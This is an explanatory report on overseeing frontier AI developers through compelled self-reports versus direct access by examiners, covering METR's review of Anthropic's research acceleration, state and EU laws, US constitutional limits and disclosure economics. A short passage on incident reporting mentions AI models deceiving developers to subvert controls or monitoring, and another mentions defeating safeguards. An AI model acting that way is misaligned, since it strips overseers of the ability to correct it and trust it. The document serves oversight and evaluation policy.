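# Compelled self-reporting versus direct access in overseeing frontier AI developers

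## Two ways to learn about an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites a US executive order, since revoked, whose reporting duties began at 10²⁶ computing operations of training. Governments have two main ways to find out how dangerous these companies' models are. One is the compelled self-report, a written statement that the law requires a company to make about itself, its models or its incidents. The other is direct access, in which an outside examiner has its own contact with the models, internal records, systems or staff instead of relying on the company's summary. The examiner may be a regulator, a government institute or a private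 evaluator.

Suppose a company has a model that only its own staff can use, and a regulator wants to know whether, and by how much, it is speeding up the company's AI research. The worry is that using AI to build better AI could make progress compound until models improve faster than anyone can check them. Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to, so the regulator has to ask the company or send someone in.

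Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered this question in its August 2026 Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its own models pose. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company acknowledged that its researchers were getting a sizeable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Such an answer gives a regulator the company's conclusion and some of its reasons, quickly and cheaply.

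Soon afterwards, from mid-August to late October, a small team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the same question using Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, this included performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised the team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models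 raised the estimated speed-up on benchmarks from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to defend.

METR is not a regulator. It came at Anthropic's invitation, and the company could decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check, midway through, of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. A government could give its examiners stronger rights of access. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that legislatures forbid companies to train frontier models unless they submit to supervision, under which public servants could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels. Even under this proposal, supervisors would start from regular written reports and ask for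 more where something worries them, so any realistic regime probably uses both ways and has to decide how much to rely on each.

### What counts as a self-report

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a full reporting duty might cover current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards in place. Most of this information appears in model reports and safety cases. A model report is a required document on one model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

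A long or confidential document is still a self-report if the company wrote it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August report. They saw more than the public did, but only Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions. A self-report may also only summarize the underlying evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report drew substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that readers got only summaries of the survey and test results.

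### Levels of access

Direct access comes in degrees. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Even this lets the examiner, rather than the company, choose the test questions. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so results depend on how well the examiner can draw out the model's abilities.

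A released model refuses many dangerous requests. These refusals are evidence about its safeguards, but they reveal little about its abilities. Developers can give examiners black-box access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse, so that examiners can measure what a user could get from the model after defeating its safeguards.

The next form of access is to the model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an examiner who can read those steps may learn that a model reached a good score by a shortcut or failed for a trivial reason, though the steps may not faithfully record what produced the answer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access with the reasoning visible, and it ran a small number of tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks,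 answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Much of what is called outside evaluation mixes direct access and self-reporting in this way, with the examiner spot-checking what the developer reports.

White-box access lets the examiner inspect or modify the model's weights and internal activity, and so look for abilities or tendencies that ordinary outputs do not reveal. Some arrangements stop partway, at what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls grey-box access, for instance to log-probabilities, the numbers from which one can work out how likely the model is to give a particular answer. The gain is easy to see with rare events. If a model gives one specific harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, an examiner who draws 1,000 samples has about a 1% chance of ever seeing it:

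$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

With log-probabilities, the examiner can compute the rate of that answer directly.

Insider access means reading internal documents and data and interviewing staff, with or without using the models. It adds the company's own knowledge of which models exist, who uses them and for what, and what worried the people who built them. METR had this type of access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that the team neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The team did learn the dates when models became available to most employees, which testing could not have revealed.

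The levels of access are only loosely ordered, because an examiner with a model's full weights may know nothing about how the company uses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) handles this by treating black-, grey- and white-box access as levels that each include the one before, and putting documents, logs, training details and helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

Examiners who work in the company's offices have more time and unplanned contact with staff, and can hear about things they would not have known to request. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later,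 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Giving an examiner more access does not necessarily give everyone else more evidence. Anthropic could require redaction, the removal of material from a document before a wider audience sees it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to take a good deal on trust. A regulator that did its own examination would see the evidence itself, but the public would still have to rely on what was published.

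Raw internal material also needs interpretation. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that METR saw that AI sped up their own work about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can do their own tasks far faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast, because a quick experiment may still have to wait for a training run or turn up nothing useful.

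### Accuracy and completeness

A written report can fail in two separate ways. It can be inaccurate, because something in it is false, or incomplete, because it leaves out something that matters.

Anthropic's August statement is a fairly clear example of a report that is accurate but incomplete. The company's central estimate of its research speed-up was just under two, so "not yet by a factor of 2" matched what it believed. But Brinsa reports that the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

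Anthropic had a reason to favor a lower figure, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The omission still mattered because the company had set itself an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and someone with only the public text could not have noticed this.

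### Four sources of a misleading report

Kolt and colleagues observe that developers may misreport deliberately or inadvertently, and that their reports may be inaccurate or incomplete. Together, these distinctions give, roughly, four cases: deliberate falsehood, selective disclosure, honest error and ignorance. The cases can look identical to outsiders, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

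A false statement is one that the company knows to be untrue. Penalties are the obvious response, and Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. But a penalty deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. That requires verification, which means checking the company's claims against evidence it did not choose.

Selective disclosure is reporting only true things, chosen so that the reader draws too favourable a conclusion. A penalty for lying does not apply, because every statement is true. A regulator can make omissions a breach by specifying in advance what a report must contain, but this covers only the items that the drafters thought of. To find other omissions, an examiner has to see the material from which the company made its selection. Whether Anthropic's August wording is selective disclosure depends on why the company chose it, which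 cannot be determined from the two texts alone.

Honest errors take much less to address. When METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. A second reader with the raw responses can catch this sort of error, and a fine would add little. (Strictly, misreporting means stating something false in a required report, whether deliberately or by mistake.) METR's larger complaint was that the survey's small sample and coarse questions made it poor evidence about overall risk. METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but called the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

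In the case of ignorance, the company does not know either. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their speed-up came from AI, and METR's figure of about 80% is a subjective estimate. If nobody has measured something, reading more documents will not help, and somebody has to run the test. But Kolt and colleagues warn that an obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This seems a decent argument for pairing any duty to report with a duty to test, or with examiners who can run tests themselves.

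### Between the two ways

Some sources of information fit neither description well. A subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, can obtain papers that a company wrote for its own use, which are less likely to be slanted for outsiders. But the people issuing the order have to know roughly what to ask for. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly so that legislators can see what the company redacted from METR's assessment. Whistleblowers know the company from inside and do not need its permission to speak, but what they reveal depends on who decides to speak and what that person saw.

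Hired auditors may see as much as any embedded examiner, but the company they check pays them and can choose someone else next year. Working without a fee solves only part of this problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, yet according to Bot Mutiny, it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion.

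### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence help show how far each way can be trusted. Economists have modeled what a firm would reveal when the law forces it to disclose. In other regulated industries, researchers have compared checked reports with unchecked ones, and companies' declared figures with independent findings. The evidence on AI itself includes studies of what developers' reports contain, risk claims assessed from both outside and inside the developer, experiments on how much access an examiner needs, and government testers' published findings.

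Most of the long-run evidence comes from the other industries. To find out how far self-reports differ from the truth, researchers would want many firms reporting the same quantity for years, and an independent measurement of it. Frontier AI has a handful of firms, and METR's insider assessment of research speed dates only from autumn 2026. Bank supervisors have long read banks' internal papers, and Wills points to aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety as other fields where regulators oversee companies that know more than the regulators do.

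Evidence from older industries is probably a better guide to when companies slant their reports than to how easily an examiner of AI developers would detect this. An inspector who doubts a factory's declared emissions can measure them, but METR's team did not fully agree on how much Anthropic had sped up, even with access to the company's internal data.

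## What the law lets regulators demand and inspect

California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws for frontier developers, and all three rely almost entirely on compelled self-reports. None of them gives officials a specific right to test a model or go through a company's internal records, and only Illinois requires outside audits, starting in 2028. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. British and US federal government testers have no such power and depend on the companies' agreement.

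| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
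| What officials may examine | Filed and published reports | Filed and published reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Documents, further information and the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the states make companies write

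The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, supplied much of the wording for the other two states' laws. All three laws apply to companies whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. With each new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers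 only a few kinds of model behavior, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control.

The laws require less for unreleased models, which were the difficulty in Anthropic's case. Every three months or so, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The company makes the assessment and decides what goes into the summary. If it has made no assessment, it has nothing to summarize, though it would then probably be violating its own framework, which has to cover internal use. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed-up would belong in such a summary only if the company had connected it to the kind of disaster the laws define.

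The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. An analysis from the California State Assembly records that legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. Under one category, which requires no injury, a company must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is probably the most useful category, but it also depends most on the company noticing the deception and judging it serious.

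California gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours, which can start once the company has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it gains less by putting off a formal conclusion. In all three states, a company that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

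### False statements and missing ones

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. "Misleading" can cover selective disclosure as well as lies. But the ban does not apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If such a law had covered Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", an attorney general would have had to argue that the omitted sentence was material to catastrophic risk, and then overcome the good-faith exception. That case looks hard to win, since the figure matched the company's central estimate.

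The attorney general would also have to find out that the sentence was omitted. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives no office a specific right to read it. State investigators still have their general powers, including subpoenas, which California has already used. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), New York's law has no such protection.

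The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large ones. Only the attorney general can sue to recover these penalties. Bad publicity may deter a company more than a fine does, but both depend on someone discovering the violation.

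### The audits that New York dropped and Illinois adopted

New York's law originally went further. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the replacement provisions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain neither requirement. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

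Unlike California, New York has a dedicated regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will receive the reports, and large developers must register with it and pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can make rules to carry out the act "as needed", whereas California's law gives its agency no such broad power. New York could perhaps use such rules to require fuller summaries. It is less clear that the rules could create a right of inspection, since the act's reporting and registration duties concern only documents that companies write.

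The office is also new. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

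Illinois restored the audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither of the other two states requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

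The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that checking a test result requires rerunning the test, but the wording fits documents better than weights, and a company would have a reasonable case for refusing.

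The audit mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework, not whether it is safe, so a weak framework that the company follows faithfully should pass. The audit may go further, though, because the auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the act, which includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this means that someone with the unredacted material must consider whether the public version gives a false impression. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it.

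The state again receives a document whose contents the company has selected. The company receives the audit report, redacts it, publishes the redacted version and sends the same version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests if officials obtain them, so its drafters evidently thought they might. An auditor who found something alarming would have to put it in a report that the company edits before the regulator reads it. The company must explain its redactions as far as it can, and the auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, which would at least help officials notice when a report rests on very little evidence.

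### Documents first, then the model: the European Union

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models because of their capabilities. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, keep technical documentation, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the providers.

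Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. This is still compelled self-reporting, but the regulator chooses the questions. It can ask about a vague sentence or request the raw results behind a summary, which the American state offices cannot do under their frontier AI laws.

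Article 92 allows direct access. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

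An API normally provides black-box access, but "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly include white-box access. The source code that runs a model reveals little about what the model can do, because its behavior depends mostly on its weights. Neither article mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff, although the Commission can do both in competition cases. The Commission could demand in writing the kind of internal data that METR saw at Anthropic, but it would need to know what to ask for.

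Article 101 backs both powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request, or that fails to provide access to a model for an evaluation. The word "incomplete" covers omissions, and because negligence is enough, an honest mistake is not by itself a defense.

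These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers have been in force for four months, which is barely enough time to get from a first request for documents to an evaluation, let alone a fine. They are therefore better evidence of what a legislature can authorize than of how companies behave when a regulator uses them.

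### Access without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works through voluntary arrangements with developers. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee found that the institute lacked statutory powers. Without them, a company can refuse testing, offer an older model or allow too little time, and the institute's only real responses are to complain or walk away. It has some reason to avoid both if it wants to test the company's next model.

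Still, voluntary access can go deeper than anything the law compels. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic went well beyond what the three American state laws provide for, and its staff interviews went beyond what Articles 91 and 92 mention. A company may give an outside evaluator it trusts things that its lawyers would resist giving an inspector. But the companies with the most to hide are probably the least likely to offer this access.

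In the United States, giving the federal government access to frontier models is formally voluntary, but developers are under pressure to do it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models, and that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the government can make refusal damaging in other ways. During the summer it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through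 a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy suggests that companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying.

The government may learn a good deal from this kind of access while everyone else learns almost nothing. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. Even which models the order covers is up to the director of the NSA, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle and that some of the testing methods should stay classified, but she objects that developers cannot predict whether a review will apply to them, how long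 it will last or how to challenge the result.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, adds a promise of outside checks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that promises "four layers of controls and auditing", with roles for outside evaluators and independent boards. The companies will work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it would be hard to accuse a company of breaking it if the company hired a friendly auditor for a week.

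Federal law could weaken or strengthen these powers. The Trump administration has directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine sees New York's and California's laws as prime targets. But a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. This would address a weakness of the Illinois audit, for which the company alone chooses among qualified auditors.

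### What the US Constitution allows

An American legislature that wanted powers like the Commission's would run into two different parts of the Constitution. A duty to write a report raises the First Amendment, because the state is compelling a company to speak. A right to inspect raises the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. (The privilege against self-incrimination may seem the obvious obstacle to compelled self-reporting, but it does not protect corporations.)

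The leading recent case on reports is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to tell the state twice a year how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these provisions were probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that they forced companies to express opinions on contested political questions, so the state had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The judges suggested that California could have asked only whether a company moderated a category of speech, without making it publish a definition. Courts are more lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell.

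Reports on frontier AI contain both facts, such as a release date or a test score, and judgements, such as whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe, which people now disagree about politically. Developers could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the same court blocked a requirement that companies assess how their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. The state would reply that those laws concerned companies' opinions about other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns the hazards of a product. The state's argument seems better, but it is weaker for the parts of a report that call for opinion.

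The First Amendment therefore gives legislators a reason to let companies write their own frameworks and summarize their own assessments, as the three states do. The company then describes what it already thinks instead of answering a contentious question that the state has framed. But this also makes the reports easier to slant and harder to compare.

The main legal issue with inspections is whether a company can object before officials look. Normally the officials need consent, a warrant, or an order that the company can contest. A warrant for a routine regulatory inspection is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the agency can show that it follows reasonable standards for choosing whom to inspect, without evidence that the company broke the law. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, officials can inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries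 without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspection must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion tightly enough to substitute for a warrant.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes that exception hard to use for AI. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, with criminal penalties for refusing. The Supreme Court struck down the demand because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Licensing requirements and sanitary standards were not enough to qualify hotels. Registering with an office in New York or Illinois would hardly make a frontier developer more closely regulated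 than a hotel. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep registers, so the city could still require hotels to keep them but could not inspect them without giving hotels a chance to object.

Within these limits, a legislature could let a regulator demand a model or a set of internal records, give the company a week or two to contest the demand before a judge, and penalize refusal after that. The regulator would mostly lose the element of surprise. This may matter little for testing a model, since a company can hardly retrain a frontier model in a week to make it look harmless, though it might send a different version or add safeguards. A company could more easily delete internal messages and test logs. The three states already make companies keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, and a similar duty to keep the underlying evidence would remove some of the advantage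 that advance notice gives a company.

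## What economic theory predicts about forced disclosure

A company that has to file a report still decides what to test, which results to mention and whether to tell the truth. Economists have modeled these decisions since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. Their earliest result was that readers who can check claims and treat silence as bad news end up learning nearly everything. But the result fails if readers cannot tell whether a company has any evidence, or how many tests it ran to get the one it reports, both of which an examiner with insider access could find out.

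### Unravelling

Suppose five AI developers have each measured the chance that their model will cause a serious accident in the next year. The figures are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A regulator knows these figures but not which developer has which. Each developer wants to look safe, and can only prove its true figure or say nothing.

If all five developers stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average figure, 3%, for each of them. The two safest developers look better if they prove their figures, so they do. That raises the average among those still silent, which gives the next safest developer a reason to prove its figure too.

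| Round | Still silent | Risk the regulator assumes for the silent | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | 1% and 2% |
| 2 | 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4%, 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | Nobody |

Only the riskiest developer has nothing to gain from speaking, and its silence gives it away. Economists call this process unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples, which the seller can label with any true statement. If the seller writes "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a reader would take Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two, but would still not learn that the company thought a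 higher figure plausible.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a "persuasion game," in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what data to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The firm can withhold any data but cannot misreport it. As long as the regulator acts on what it reads, the firm discloses everything that matters to the decision. If the regulator ignores reports, the firm has no reason to make them informative. Milgrom sets this case aside as unnatural, but it may be a real risk for a new office with few staff and many filings.

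If unravelling worked perfectly, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a ban on lying. Grossman draws this conclusion for cases where disclosure is free. He also argues that a broad duty can do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions will disclose so much that buyers cannot find the important parts. But he concedes that a duty may help buyers who do not know what to ask, and he recommends "extreme caution" in applying his conclusion, because it fails when disclosure is costly.

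Disclosure often harms frontier developers, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors. Suppose that proving its figure harms each of the five developers as much as looking 1.2 percentage points riskier would. The developers at 1% and 2% still disclose. The developer at 3% stays silent, because disclosing would make it look only one point safer than staying in a silent group that averages 4%. The regulator then cannot distinguish it from the two riskiest developers. Redactions are similarly ambiguous because they may protect a trade secret or hide bad news.

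Milgrom himself points out another weakness in his model, which assumes that the buyer can verify not only each piece of data but also the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Someone who receives twelve test results from an AI developer cannot tell from the report whether there was a thirteenth. Milgrom suggested modeling a seller whose total amount of data the buyer cannot verify, and economists soon took up a simple version of this problem.

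### When some companies have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price if released but would not help competitors. He argues that because some managers have no information, those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, develop the idea further. Investors cannot tell whether silent managers lack information or are withholding it, so disclosure is only partial.

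A simple case shows how much companies can hide. Let $v$ be the safety of a company's model, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). A share $q$ of companies have no evidence about $v$ and cannot prove that they have none. The others know $v$ and can prove it or stay silent. The regulator gives every silent company the same safety score, $t$, which is the average $v$ among silent companies.

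A company with evidence discloses if its $v$ is above $t$ and hides it otherwise. The silent group therefore contains companies without evidence, which make up a share $q$ of all companies and have an average safety of $1/2$. It also contains companies that are hiding results, which make up a share $(1-q)t$ and have an average safety of $t/2$. The average of the whole group has to equal $t$:

$$t = \frac{q \cdot \frac{1}{2} + (1-q)\,t \cdot \frac{t}{2}}{q + (1-q)\,t}$$

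Multiplying out gives $(1-q)t^2 + 2qt - q = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{q} - q}{1-q} = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

If a quarter of companies have no evidence, $\sqrt{q}$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so companies with evidence hide the worst third of their results. We can check this by averaging the safety of the silent companies. A quarter of all companies are silent because they have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. Another quarter (a third of the remaining three quarters) are silent because they are hiding their results, and their average safety is 1/6. The average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 1/3, which equals $t$, as required.

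Because of the square root, a small share of companies without evidence lets a much larger share hide bad results. If only 1% of companies have no evidence, the others can still hide the worst 9% of results. Nine out of ten silent companies are then hiding something. The regulator may know this proportion, but it does not know which silent companies actually have no evidence.

This seems a fair description of the confidential summaries that large developers send to state offices about the risks of using their models internally. An official who receives a thin summary cannot tell whether the company found little or barely looked. The official is worse off than the regulator in the model, who knows $q$, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them have tested for a new kind of risk.

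### Choosing which test to report

In Dye's model a company has one piece of evidence or none. AI developers can run the same test many times, with different prompts, tools or versions of a model, and choose which run to report. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a single run of a test misses it with probability 0.2. If the company does five independent runs and reports only the most reassuring one, the report reveals the danger only if all five runs catch it. The chance that the report misses it is

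$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

With ten runs the chance rises to 0.89. The company has reported a real result from a decent test, so this is selective disclosure.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the company chose which run to report. Suppose the regulator starts with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, a safe model always passes, and a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing each run. A clean result from one run chosen in advance lowers the probability of danger to about 17%. A clean result that the company picked from five runs lowers it only to about 40%. If the company reported all five runs and all were clean, the probability would be about 0.03%.

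Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the seller's $N$ results. The seller shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those shown. This assumption keeps the buyer from being fooled, but only because the buyer knows $N$.

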